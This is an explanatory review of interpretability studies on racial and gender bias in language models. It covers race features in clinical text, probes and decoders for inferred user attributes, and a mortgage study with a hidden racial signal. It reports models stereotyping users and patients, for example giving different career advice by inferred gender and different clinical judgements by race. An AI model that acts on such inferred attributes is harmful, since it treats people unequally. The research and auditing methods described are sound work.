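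The feature can clearly change the answer, but these figures probably overstate the effect of a patient's race. The researchers chose the steering strength $\alpha$ on 100 other accounts, using the share of "yes" answers divided by a measure of how garbled the text was, which favours whichever strength produces the most "yes" answers in readable text. The comparison with white patients is also uneven, because the researchers had to steer features from later layers for "white". In the middle layers, those features also fired on phrases like "white blood cell".

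A more serious problem is that the Black feature also fires on gunshot wounds and prison. Steering it may add those associations along with race, and a history of violence is a more understandable reason to expect belligerence. Comparing pairs of notes that differ only in the patient's stated race would separate the effect of race from that of the other associations. Ahsan and Wallace used such pairs for other questions but not for this one.

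An earlier study from the same group, *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025), did make that comparison. It took OLMo-7B's activations for "The patient is Black" or "The patient is White" and inserted them while the model read 1,000 accounts of women with anxiety. The model judged patients to be at risk of depression about 8 percentage points more often when the activations came from "The patient is Black". Stating race in the prompt produced a difference in the same direction, so the effect isn't just a product of the intervention.

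In the belligerence test, none of the explanations mentioned race, even though the prompt had made the models name it at the start of the same output. In one example, the steered model answered yes and cited stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition. Ahsan and Wallace conclude that clinicians should not rely on such explanations to show whether race influenced an answer. But their prompt asked for the answer before the reasoning, so the explanations were justifications after the fact. Reasoning written before the answer might mention race more often.

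### Matched cases and ablation

The effect of ablation depended on the task. Ahsan and Wallace first asked the models to invent a patient with a given condition. When the smaller model invented patients with a history of cocaine abuse, 88 percent were Black. Ablating the Black feature lowered this to 46 percent, while instructing the model to avoid stereotypes lowered it to 64 percent. In the larger model, 99 percent of invented patients with uterine fibroids were Black, and ablation lowered this to 73 percent.

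The researchers also tested tasks closer to clinical use. They took accounts of real hospital stays, wrote "African-American" into one copy and "white" into the other, and asked the models whether the patient was at risk of a condition. For pain treatment, they used 100 pairs of written cases in which every patient should receive medication. They scored each answer by its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". They then ablated every feature they judged to be about race or ethnicity, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger.

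| Question | Model | Black minus white, log-odds of "yes" | Odds of "yes" multiplied by | Change in score after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 | 1.16 | 0.8% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 0.18 | 1.20 | 1.1% |
| Pain medication | 2B | 0.17 | 1.19 | 0.01% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 | 1.67 | 2.9% |
| Pain medication | 9B | −0.20 | 0.82 | 0.3% |

All five racial gaps were statistically significant. A factor of 1.67 would turn a 50 percent chance of "yes" into about 62 percent. For pain medication, the smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured white patients. Fibroids and gestational hypertension are more common among Black women, but Ahsan and Wallace argue that this doesn't justify a difference, because the question was what the individual patient's notes show and the two copies contained the same medical evidence.

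The last column measures how far ablation moved the answer score, not how far it narrowed the racial gap. A small change in the score could in principle remove all of the bias. If the score were 5.00 for the Black version of a case and 4.85 for the white one, lowering only the first by 3 percent would close the gap. The researchers also measured the gap directly and found that ablation reduced it by 0.05 for fibroids (about a tenth) and 0.03 for gestational hypertension (about a sixth), with no effect on the other three tasks. Ablating race features in five consecutive layers barely moved the scores any further. Telling the model not to make assumptions about race worked better. It reduced the gap in four of the five tasks, although for cocaine abuse it tipped the model towards "yes" for white patients.

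So the models used race in these decisions, but most of its effect did not pass through the features labelled as race. In Northeastern University's *New research decodes hidden bias in health care LLMs*, Ahsan suggests using a race feature's activation as a sign that "race is being factored in and it's informing the output". The finding weakens the case for that use, because a race feature may fire without affecting the answer, and race may also affect the answer through other features.

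### Looking for the other route

One possible explanation is that the models represent race in many places. Ahsan and colleagues found some support for this by trying to change the patient's race in invented cases. In Gemma 2 9B, replacing activations at a single layer produced the intended race at most 24 percent of the time, while replacing them at several neighbouring layers together produced it 91 percent of the time. Gender was easier to change from a single layer. But if spreading across layers were the whole explanation, ablating race features in five layers should have helped more than it did. Ahsan and Wallace also suggest that race may be entangled with clinical concepts, so that a feature for a disease could carry part of the racial signal and removing that feature would also remove medical information.

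Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested another explanation, that a model uses some features to recognise race and different ones to stereotype. They gave Gemma 2 9B lists of eight words and asked it to write one of four races after each. For first names, they measured how often the answer was correct. For occupations such as "janitor" and "CEO" there is no correct answer, so they measured how unevenly the model assigned races to each one:

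$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_{c} P(c)\,\log_2 \frac{P(c)}{1/4}$$

Here $P(c)$ is the share of answers that give race $c$. The result is 0 if all four races are equally common, 1 if the model splits its answers equally between two races, and 2 if it always gives the same race.

The researchers made two lists of features from the names task, each with 100 features per layer. One list had the features whose activation correlated most strongly with race. The other had those with the largest estimated effect on the answer, using the method Marks and colleagues had applied to biographies. The researchers then ablated different combinations.

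| Features ablated | Correct on names | Unevenness on occupations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Correlated with race | 95.2% | 1.125 |
| Large effect on the answer | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Large effect, but not on the correlation list | 93.1% | 0.615 |
| On both lists | 95.1% | 1.784 |

Removing the features that correlated with race made the stereotyping worse. Removing the features with a large effect reduced it by a third and lowered accuracy on names by only two points, and nearly all of that reduction came from features not on the correlation list. This fits the clinical result, since Ahsan and Wallace found their main feature through its correlation with race and chose the others by their labels. The comparison isn't exact, because Ahsan and Wallace ablated fewer than ten features in a layer, while Shan and Mueller ablated up to 100.

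It is less clear what the effective features represent. Their public labels mention dates, numbers, programming syntax and scientific methods. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model treats formal language as a sign of competence and associates competence with race. But their prompts contain little formal prose, only a list of words and layout instructions, so these features may just respond to the format. When the researchers asked for the race before the word instead of after it, every ablation increased the racial unevenness.

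Whether choosing features by effect worked better also depended on the attribute. When the model assigned education levels to occupations, ablating the high-effect features increased the bias by 75.5 percent, while ablating the correlated ones reduced it by 30.7 percent. In a separate test of gender stereotypes in ordinary sentences, ablating either set reduced bias by almost the same amount. The experiments are evidence that recognition and stereotyping have separate mechanisms in one race task, but they don't give auditors a general rule for finding the features that cause stereotyping.

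Changes in format also caused trouble in decisions about people. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, gave Gemma 2B invented college applications in which only the name suggested the applicant's race. They searched for a part of the activation that, when copied from one applicant to another, changed the decision as swapping their names would. The best version took up 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions, which suggests that a handful of race features could miss a lot. Replacing this part with its average over all applicants reduced the racial bias by 58 percent. A similar search on hiring decisions led to a 38 percent reduction.

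The part found for admissions also reduced bias in hiring, though removing random directions produced much of the same reduction. The intervention made the model reject nearly everyone when the researchers presented the same applications as bulleted lists. When the application stated the applicant's race, the intervention did no better than averaging the entire activation. An auditor should therefore run these tests on applications in the exact format the deployed system receives.

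The difference between stated and implied race also appears in clinical text. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Race, Ethnicity and Their Implication on Bias in Large Language Models*, fitted separate probes to MIMIC-III sentences that state a patient's race and to sentences that only hint at it through a language or country of origin. The probes for stated race pointed to general terms such as "African", while those for implied race pointed to places such as Haiti and Moscow. The researchers then had three models guess patients' race from the hints. Suppressing neurons for stated race eliminated the models' most common error, but suppressing neurons for languages and countries only reduced it. Guessing race is not a decision about care, so this doesn't show that either group of neurons affects treatment.

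The neurons for languages and countries still matter to an auditor, because a patient who needs an interpreter could receive worse care regardless of race. Ahsan and Wallace's race features include several for nationality and spoken language. They ablated all the race features together, so their experiment can't show whether language had a separate effect.

### Heart valves under "vehicle maintenance"

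Ahsan and Wallace chose most of the race features by label, so a wrong label could have kept a relevant feature off their list. They knew that labels were a problem. On Neuronpedia, one feature in the smaller model had the label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in discharge summaries it often fired on heart valve replacements and tube changes. The label was reasonable for the general texts it was based on, which also discussed replacing things, but it was useless for clinical notes.

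The researchers therefore had Llama 3.1 70B write new labels from passages in discharge summaries. Some labels changed completely:

| Public label | New label from discharge summaries |
|---|---|
| Vehicle maintenance and repairs | Medical procedures or replacements, often involving valves or other devices |
| Highway development and improvements | Vascular access, dialysis or blood flow |
| Items and services that require stock management | Administrative steps in patient care, such as scheduling and discharge |

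The highway feature fires on words such as "bypass", which can mean a road or an operation. An auditor who searched the public labels for "kidney", "dialysis" or "illness" would miss it. An auditor of a car insurer's model might also see a feature labelled "vehicle maintenance", assume it was a legitimate factor and exclude it from testing, even though it was responding to heart surgery in some customers' letters.

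New labels don't make a keyword search reliable either. One feature in the larger model was labeled as being about Russian patients, but the researchers checked its passages and found that it fired on any ethnicity. The new label for the smaller model's main race feature mentions only "African-American", so a search for "prison" or "cocaine" would have missed it. The researchers found those associations by reading the passages. Labels based on what activates a feature can also miss what the feature does, as with the "John" neuron in Llama. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) had language models label one feature from its strongest passages and again from text produced by steering it, and the second set of labels revealed a function the first had missed.

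Instead of relabelling a general dictionary, *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) takes the more expensive approach of training new SAEs on medical text.

A feature can also fail to fire on its concept in another language, as the "living room" feature did in French. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, selected features in Gemma 3 27B that fired on the same sentence in English and Russian and whose public labels described its content. In the deepest layer tested, these features failed to fire on 7 percent of reworded English sentences and 30 percent of Serbian translations. The selection favours English and Russian, so the gap between English and Serbian is probably an upper bound. But even with the same Serbian words, the features missed 26 percent of sentences written in the Latin alphabet and 35 percent in Cyrillic. One feature labelled "diseases and conditions"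 did not fire on a Serbian sentence about infectious diseases.

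## Chatbots that infer who the user is

Chatbot users seldom describe themselves in the detail that a discharge summary gives about a patient, but their messages contain hints. *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2024) shows a conversation in Portuguese in which ChatGPT used masculine forms for the user, then switched to a feminine adjective after the user mentioned wearing a dress. Portuguese grammar exposes ChatGPT's guess about the user's gender, but in English the user would see no sign of it, even if it went on to affect the advice.

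Researchers use the term *user model* for the attributes that a chatbot represents about the person it is talking to. These could include attributes that the user never stated and no company recorded, such as religion or marital status, and inferring them may count as processing personal data. Cywiński's group had to train its models to know a user's gender, whereas an ordinary chatbot would have learned to guess it without anyone intending it to.

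### Role-played users

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for an internal model of the user in Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chat model. They needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. This produced between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations for each attribute.

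They then fitted two kinds of linear probe. The reading probes, which they applied after adding a prompt that asked the model about the user, reached accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. The control probes, which they used for steering, read the activations at the end of the user's own message and reached 0.91 to 0.96. In a trial with 19 real users, the dashboard's guesses were right 78 percent of the time.

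In one steering example, a user in Boston asked for the best way to get to Hawaii. With socioeconomic status set to "middle", the model mentioned direct and connecting flights. With it set to "low", the model said there were no direct flights. At least one of these answers must be false.

### What the words alone give away

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on the same role-played conversations without using a language model. Its only inputs were which short sequences of words and letters each conversation contained.

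| Attribute | Chance | Words only | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe scored within the margin of error of the word classifier, and every control probe scored slightly below it. The classifier did about as well when it was given only the user's side of the conversation, so the clues are in what the role-players wrote. Some of these clues are probably habits of the model playing the user. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90 on the three attributes that allowed this comparison.

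Garg proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The *floor* is the best score that anyone can get from a restricted description of the input, such as its wording. The *ceiling* is the best score that the full input allows. The *headroom* is the distance between them, and the normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

$$U = \frac{R - F}{C - F}$$

where $R$ is the probe's score, $F$ the floor and $C$ the ceiling. One of Garg's examples is a probe on the largest Llama-2 model that predicts where in the world a named place lies. The spelling of the name alone gives a floor of 0.61, because many names reveal their language or country, and the probe scores 0.91. The true ceiling is unknown, so Garg sets it to 1, which can only lower a positive result. The normalised score is then 0.30 / 0.39, or about 0.77, so the model knows a good deal about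 geography that the spelling doesn't reveal.

For gender in Chen's conversations, the same calculation gives 0.02 / 0.08, or 0.25. But the 95 percent interval for this floor runs from 0.89 to 0.94, so the result could be anywhere from 0.45 down to 0. Because the floor is so close to the maximum score, the normalised score is mostly noise, and Garg recommends comparing the raw scores instead.

The result removes the evidence for a user model but doesn't show that no such model exists. Suppose one chatbot infers the user's age and another merely keeps the user's words in its activations. If the words alone are enough to reach 0.98, a probe can reach 0.98 on both chatbots, so the score can't be used to distinguish them. A useful test needs conversations in which the classifier can't predict the answer from the wording.

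Garg's analysis covers only the role-played conversations. It does not affect the Hawaii result, which depends on how the model behaves after the intervention, not on the probe's accuracy. The 78 percent figure for real users still has no baseline of its own.

### Cues that the probe has never seen

One way to lower the floor is to train a probe on one kind of clue and test it on another. Garg gives an example with true and false statements. A word classifier trained on number comparisons scored 0.49 on Spanish–English translations, no better than guessing, while published probes on a model's activations scored 0.97. The classifier had learned the wording of the number sentences, which did not help with translations.

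In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) used this design for user attributes. They wrote 2,500 prompts in which users state their gender (male or female), race (Black or white) and class (rich or poor), and fitted probes on four open models from France, China and the United States. They read the activations at the end of the prompt, without asking the model anything about the user. On stated attributes, the probes' AUC was above 0.98 for the three larger models and above 0.92 for the smallest.

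They then applied the same probes to prompts that give only a name, a job or a preference. In the French model, Magistral, the gender probe separated common male and female first names with an AUC of 0.989, and the race probe separated surnames common among Black Americans from those common among white Americans with an AUC of 0.984. They also compared the probes' output for 50 occupations with US labour statistics. The table gives the rank correlations.

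| Model | Gender probe and share of women in the job | Class probe and hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Magistral 24B | 0.79 | 0.43 |

For tastes and possessions, GPT-OSS was compared with an existing survey in which 398 people in the United States rated 59 items, such as golf, beer and minivans. The model matched the survey on which of two items was more typical of one gender or race for about 80 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On class, it matched the survey for 68 percent of pairs, but was barely better than chance when the items were music or clothes.

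Nobody has published a word-only floor for these tests, but it should be near chance, because a classifier trained only on the words of sentences like "I'm a woman" can't learn that most plumbers are men. The link between plumbers and men must come from the model. In the public training data of OLMo2-1B, the smallest model, the share of women in texts about an occupation correlates at 0.80 with the gender that the probe infers for it. Garg's objection therefore doesn't undermine the transfer to new cues.

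The model may attach the attribute to the user or only to the word. Word embeddings in 2018 already linked names to race and religion, though they had no users. Viégas and Wattenberg asked whether the model has "a world model or a word model?" To test this, they gave it sentences such as "I have a Rolls-Royce car" and "George told me his friend has a Rolls-Royce car", varying the brand from Kia upwards, and compared the socioeconomic probe's predictions. They took the comparison as evidence that the model represents the user, though their slides give no figures.

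Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained their probes to distinguish the user's attributes from other people's. Each prompt that states an attribute of the user also describes somebody else, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich". They tested this on new sentences that state the other person's race or wealth. A harder test would use indirect cues, such as a user mentioning that her brother is a plumber. If the gender probe shifts towards "male", it is still responding to the words in the prompt rather than to the user's gender.

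### Miso soup and clothing design

Users usually reveal who they are over several messages. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) built 14,000 conversations from templates to test how this affects three open chat models. The simulated user's first message either states an age, gender, race or socioeconomic status or gives no such information. Six rounds of small requests about food, drinks, hobbies or teasing by friends follow. The topics are either neutral, like bread, or stereotypical of some group, like miso soup.

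The researchers trained their probes only on the opening messages and included a "no information" class. Before reading the activations, they added the words "I think the race of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, the probe on Gemma 2 9B predicted an Asian user in 98.8 percent of conversations, compared with 7.4 percent after neutral topics. On Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6 percent and zero. A word classifier trained on the opening messages would have had no examples of topics such as miso soup, so the objection does not apply to this result either.

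When the user asked directly about an attribute, as in "What is my race?", no model named the stereotyped group in more than 2 percent of answers. Indirect requests sometimes revealed the group a model had inferred. For example, when asked for a story about the user attending a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

Stereotypes could even outweigh what users had said about themselves. After conversations about topics stereotypically associated with another gender, the probe on Llama assigned the wrong gender up to 38.6 percent of the time. In Gemma, the stereotypes also affected the answers, and between 7.8 and 26.3 percent more of its replies to indirect requests mentioned the stereotyped gender. If an auditor builds matched pairs by stating an attribute in the first line, and the rest of the conversation points to another group, the two conversations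 may not differ as intended.

The probes were sometimes unreliable. For Llama and Gemma, the age probe drifted towards "child" during neutral conversations, presumably because of the probe more than the models. The templates are also much tidier than real chats.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, measured how much that tidiness matters. They trained some probes on prompts that open with an explicit cue about the user, and others on a mixture of real chat logs and adversarial prompts. No one knew the true attributes of the people in the chat logs, so the target was the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user. The table shows the F1 score for three models, averaged over the possible values of each attribute.

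| Probe trained on | Tested on explicit cues | Tested on chats and adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit cues | 0.98–0.99 | 0.39–0.43 |
| Chats and adversarial prompts | 0.58–0.72 | 0.70–0.72 |

The probes trained on explicit cues are close to perfect on other explicit cues and poor on everything else. The comparison is somewhat unfair to demographic probes, because eight of the 13 attributes concern things like the user's mood or trust in AI. Even so, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's success with single sentences about a name or a job may not carry over to a long, rambling chat. An auditor learns very little if this kind of probe finds no trace of a user's religion in such a chat.

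### From the guess to the advice

A high floor does not weaken evidence from steering. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti steered models along the directions their probes had found, then asked the models to guess whether the user's first name was Luna or Max, whether the user's parents were from France or Nigeria, and whether the user lived in the South Bronx or Manhattan. The answers shifted steadily with steering strength. But answering these questions takes little more than the stereotype itself, so the answers do not show that the models would treat the user differently.

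The Hawaii flights example comes closer to different treatment, but it is less clear what the researchers steered. They derived the steering direction from role-played conversations, so it may reflect the tone and vocabulary that GPT-3.5 gives to poor characters as well as poverty itself. In Holmov and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, steering one attribute flipped 78 percent of the model's answers about that attribute and 37 percent of its answers about the other twelve. A change in advice after steering for gender could therefore be partly due to income or education.

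Steering also worked badly for making a model ignore the user's identity. Neplenbroek and colleagues could usually steer a model back to the group the user had stated, but when they steered towards "no information", the answers to indirect requests mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

The best evidence of an effect on users comes from an experiment that doesn't require reading a model's activations. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti asked two OpenAI models, the open GPT-OSS and the commercial GPT-5 (since replaced), to choose between two jobs for the user. They used 200 pairs of one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female job, such as doctor and nurse. The system prompt presented the user's sport as something the chatbot remembered from earlier conversations. GPT-5 recommended the stereotypically male job in 82.7 percent of cases when the sport was associated with men and in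 62.5 percent when it was associated with women.

The second percentage is ambiguous. The paper's text gives it as the share of male jobs, but its methods and the figure's caption describe the share of "stereotypical" recommendations, which for a female-associated sport would mean female jobs. The sport changes the advice on either reading, but the second reading would mean that GPT-5 recommended the male job to only 37.5 percent of these users, and that the gap is 45 percentage points instead of 20.

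When users asked for the same advice "as a man" or "as a woman", GPT-5 refused more than 98 percent of the time and requested more context. An auditor who tests only with stated gender would get almost only refusals and might conclude that the model doesn't use gender in career advice.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that GPT-5 infers the user's gender and acts on it. They could not probe GPT-5, whose activations are not public, so this conclusion is a guess based on its behaviour and on the open models. A simpler explanation is that a sport is evidence of a person's interests, and a model might recommend physical work to someone who boxes without representing gender at all. This could be tested directly in GPT-OSS by ablating its gender direction. If the sport then stopped affecting the advice, it was probably doing so through gender. The researchers steered that direction only for the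 guessing questions.

A second experiment is less open to this explanation. The researchers gave GPT-OSS only a first name and asked it to suggest a sport. It suggested dance, hip-hop and zumba twice as often for female-sounding names, and jiu-jitsu, taekwondo and powerlifting more than twice as often for male-sounding ones. A name carries no information about someone's interests except through the group it suggests. The experiment used only ten names, so one or two unusual ones could have influenced the result, and a stereotyped sport suggestion does little harm. But the same pattern could matter more in advice about loans or medical treatment, and chatbots often have the user's name. By June 2024, ChatGPT had stored the first names of 15 percent of its users.

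Even if the model suggests jobs based on the gender it infers from a user's sport, it may penalize people whom an audit by gender would place in the other group. A man who does ballet would get the advice the model associates with women. Comparing the average advice given to men and women would understate the effect, because some members of each group receive the other group's treatment.

### A decoder that answers in words

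A probe can detect only the attribute it was trained to detect. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a report by the research organisation Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a more flexible decoder, a language model that takes another model's activations and a question, such as what nationality the model has inferred for the user, and answers in ordinary language. It is the same general kind of tool as the activation oracles that auditors used on models with planted behaviours.

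To train the decoder, the researchers needed activations for which they knew the right answers. They took 80 attributes, from exercise habits to religious affiliation, and wrote system prompts that each revealed one, such as a note that the user exercises a few times a month. They paired each prompt with a question whose answer should depend on the attribute, such as how many calories to eat per day, and kept the pair only if the model's answer reflected the attribute. Then they gave the decoder the activations from the question alone. The calorie question doesn't mention how often the user exercises, so the model must have carried that information forward from the system prompt.

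To test whether the decoder could read attributes it had not been trained on, the researchers left out gender, age group, religious affiliation, geographic region, employment status and marital status. Four of these six are unlisted attributes of the kind fairness audits often skip. In most tests, the decoder read unfamiliar attributes at least as well as the researchers could by asking the model an open question. The exception was a set of self-descriptions where it had to identify the user's country, occupation or religion, each from more than 60 possibilities.

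Accuracy was much lower with real people. On conversations whose users had reported their gender in a survey, the decoder for Llama 3.1 8B was right 61 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent when the model was asked directly. The decoder for the 70-billion-parameter version was right 47 percent of the time, about the same as guessing at random between "male" and "female", although asking that model directly did far worse.

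Low accuracy is partly to be expected, since the decoder should report the model's guess even when that guess is wrong. Choi and colleagues therefore also compared the decoder's answers with the gender the 8B model gave the user when it wrote a made-up biography or obituary of them. The two matched 73 percent of the time, more often than with a probe trained on users' true gender, which suggests that the decoder picks up the model's guess. But the decoder started as a copy of the model it reads, and the activations still contain information about the user's words. The decoder might recover those words and make the same guess itself, in which case the agreement would not show that the original model had already made one. Comparing the decoder with a baseline that uses only the user's words would not settle this, because the decoder can also use its own knowledge of the world.

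The researchers could not run this comparison for religion or marital status in real conversations because they needed a request that would reveal the model's belief without influencing it, and most requests were biased. When they asked for a story about the user, for example, the main character was almost always a woman. They found usable requests only for gender, and only in the smaller model. An audit based only on outputs would have the same difficulty.

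The decoder is useful for finding unlisted attributes mainly because an auditor could ask it what the model assumes about a user without suggesting an answer. Its training included open questions. In the reported accuracy tests, however, the researchers named the attribute and listed its possible values, so the scores do not measure how often the decoder would mention religion unprompted or how often it would make something up. A fair test would be to ask the decoder the open question about thousands of conversations, collect the attributes it mentions, and count how many a matched-pair test confirms.

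The method by Holmov and colleagues still needs a list of attributes in advance, and they leave open-ended discovery to future work. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) took a step towards it in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, with a decoder that first reduces the activations to a short list of active concepts and then answers questions from that list. An auditor could read the list as well as the answer, much as they could read SAE features. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* lists questions that overseers would like to answer, including whether a model treats users differently after inferring something about their identity, "and along what axis".

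## Mortgage decisions: equal approval rates with a racial signal inside

In one of the chatbot experiments, a first name changed which sport a model suggested. Mortgage applications also include names, and much more depends on them. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a draft from May 2026, Jagdish Tripathy and Marcus Buckmann of the Bank of England tested whether a language model approves fewer mortgages for applicants with names common among Black Americans. It did not, so they looked for racial bias in its activations.

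The study directly tests whether activations can reveal a bias before any unequal treatment appears. It can't show whether they reveal attributes that nobody thought of, because auditors already check for race. The setting is partly hypothetical, since conventional credit models still beat language models on tables of financial data, and lenders are more likely to use language models to extract information from text.

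### 1,500 pairs of applications

The researchers wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications for Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google with 48 layers. Each application listed a name, a credit score band, an income, a loan amount, the loan's share of the property's value and a US county. The applications in a pair differed only in the name. One used a name from a list of 15 Black-associated names, and the other used a name from a list of 15 white-associated names. The model had to answer A for approval or B for refusal. Its decision is the letter with the higher score $z$, and the margin $M = z_A - z_B$ measures its confidence.

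The model approved 27.27 percent of the applications with white-associated names and 27.13 percent of those with Black-associated names. In 1,478 pairs, both halves got the same decision. In 12 pairs only the applicant with the white-associated name got the mortgage, and in 10 only the other applicant did. The uncertainty depends almost entirely on these 22 discordant pairs:

$$\hat{d} = \frac{12 - 10}{1500} = 0.13\%, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{12 + 10 - (12-10)^2/1500}}{1500} = 0.31\%$$

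The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.6 percentage points, either way, so the true gap could be anywhere from 0.5 points in favour of Black-associated names to 0.7 points in favour of white-associated ones. The pairing makes this a fairly precise test, since without it the interval would extend about 3.2 points either way. But if the true gap were at the end favouring white-associated names, about 750 of every 100,000 Black applicants would lose a mortgage because of their names.

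An auditor could narrow this range without looking inside the model. If the share of discordant pairs stayed the same, about 4,600 pairs would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of half a point, and about 115,000 pairs would do the same for a tenth of a point. A program can easily write that many applications. The test should also use more than 30 names, since more applications with the same names can't show how the model treats other names.

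An average over all applications can also hide a larger gap among borderline ones. If only one application in five is close enough to the cut-off for a name to matter, the uncertainty for that group is about 3 points either way. The margin $M$ is a more sensitive measure because it can shift even when the decision stays the same. Tripathy and Buckmann found no significant racial difference in the margin either, after allowing for credit score and the other fields.

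The 22 discordant pairs also show that the name can change the model's decision, though there is no evidence of a disparity between the two groups. The model always picks the higher-scoring letter, so apart from rounding errors, only the name can have changed those decisions.

### One percent of the activation

To look for race inside the model, the researchers took the activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. For each layer $l$ they averaged the difference between the two halves of every pair:

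$$\mu^l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^l_{i,\text{Black}} - h^l_{i,\text{white}}\right)$$

The length of this vector grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies a racial signal through its layers and suppresses it at the end.

The racial difference starts to grow at layer 24 and peaks at layer 46, but this growth is less striking because the activations themselves grew roughly in proportion. The researchers found that the difference was about 1 percent of the activation's size at both layers.

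Rescaling may also explain the fall from 1,200 to 8. Models of this kind rescale their activations just before producing an output, and the study's software library normally reports the last layer's activations after that step. Dividing the difference by the size of the activation in the last layer too would show whether the model really suppresses anything there.

Any two lists of names will produce some difference in the activations. As a placebo test, the researchers built pairs in which both names came from the same racial group. The average difference was much smaller, even relative to the size of the activations. This suggests that the model represents something that separates the two lists of names, but the test has two weaknesses:

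- If the researchers assigned names from one list to the two sides at random, most differences would cancel in the average, whatever the names had in common. Splitting the names into two fixed groups on some other ground, such as length, would be a stricter comparison.
- The names may also suggest social class or age, so the difference between the lists may not be purely racial.

### Turning approvals into refusals

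The researchers then tested whether the difference could affect decisions. They steered the model by adding $\alpha\mu^l$ to push towards the Black-associated names, or subtracting it to push towards the white-associated ones, at strengths $\alpha$ from 5 to 40. They used 100 of the pairs, in which the model had approved 32 applicants with white-associated names and 31 with Black-associated names.

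| Name and original decision | Pushed towards | Effect on Gemma's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| White-associated, approved | Black-associated | Nearly all refused at strength 40 in layers 18 to 24 |
| Black-associated, approved | White-associated | Apparently little change |
| White-associated, refused | Black-associated | Little change |
| Black-associated, refused | White-associated | Little change |

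The second row is uncertain because the draft's text seems to describe these applicants as refused.

Tripathy and Buckmann see this asymmetry as a directional bias that an audit of outputs can't detect. They expect a model that treated the groups symmetrically to change its decisions about equally often in the first two rows. But even if steering had a perfectly symmetrical effect, no decisions would change in the second and third rows. Suppose that steering towards Black-associated names lowers the margin by 3 and steering towards white-associated names raises it by 3. Approved applicants in the second row would then become more securely approved, and refused applicants in the third would become more securely refused.

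The first and last rows are therefore the ones to compare, but the starting margin affects that comparison. A push of 3 can turn an approval with a margin of 2 into a refusal, but it can't turn a refusal with a margin of −6 into an approval. The study's credit scores start at 300 and the model's margin begins to rise only at around 600, so many of the refused applicants were probably far below the cut-off. Comparing approved and refused applicants who are equally far from the cut-off would show how much asymmetry remains.

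The results also differed between models. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct also had equal approval rates and a growing internal difference, but steering worked best in its later layers and on applicants with Black-associated names, the opposite of Gemma. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had equal approval rates too, but steering didn't reliably change its decisions. In the layers where steering had an effect, A and B together received less than half of the model's probability, so it was no longer answering in the required form. The researchers suspect this is because the model is small, and they don't take the result as evidence that the model is robust.

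In separate experiments, changes to the instructions and a small amount of further training also made Gemma's approval rates unequal.

### Forty times the natural difference

Swapping the name moves the activation along $\mu$ by the length of $\mu$ on average, which is about 1 percent of the activation's size. Steering at strength 40 moves it 40 times as far, or about 40 percent of the activation's size. Even the lowest steering strength in the study moved it five times as far as swapping the name does.

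In the matched pairs, changing the name already produced the signal's full natural difference in every layer, and approval rates stayed equal to within about 0.6 points. So steering shows what the signal could do if something amplified it, but not that it affects decisions in ordinary use. Tripathy and Buckmann accept that the outputs are fair and argue only that the hidden signal is a vulnerability.

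The name alone may still have a small effect. Suppose a push of 40 is just enough to turn an approval with a margin of 2 into a refusal. If the effect is proportional to the push, the name alone shifts the margin by 0.05, which would change only the closest decisions. The resulting gap could easily be too small to detect with 1,500 pairs. But networks rarely respond in proportion to such large pushes, so an auditor can't rely on dividing by 40 to estimate the name's effect.

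Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this problem directly on two language tasks. They gave a model prompts in which the worked examples had wrong answers, then steered it towards doing the task correctly. For comparison, they measured the improvement from copying in the activations of a correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later one. The table gives each intervention's effect as a share of that improvement.

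| Intervention at one layer | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |
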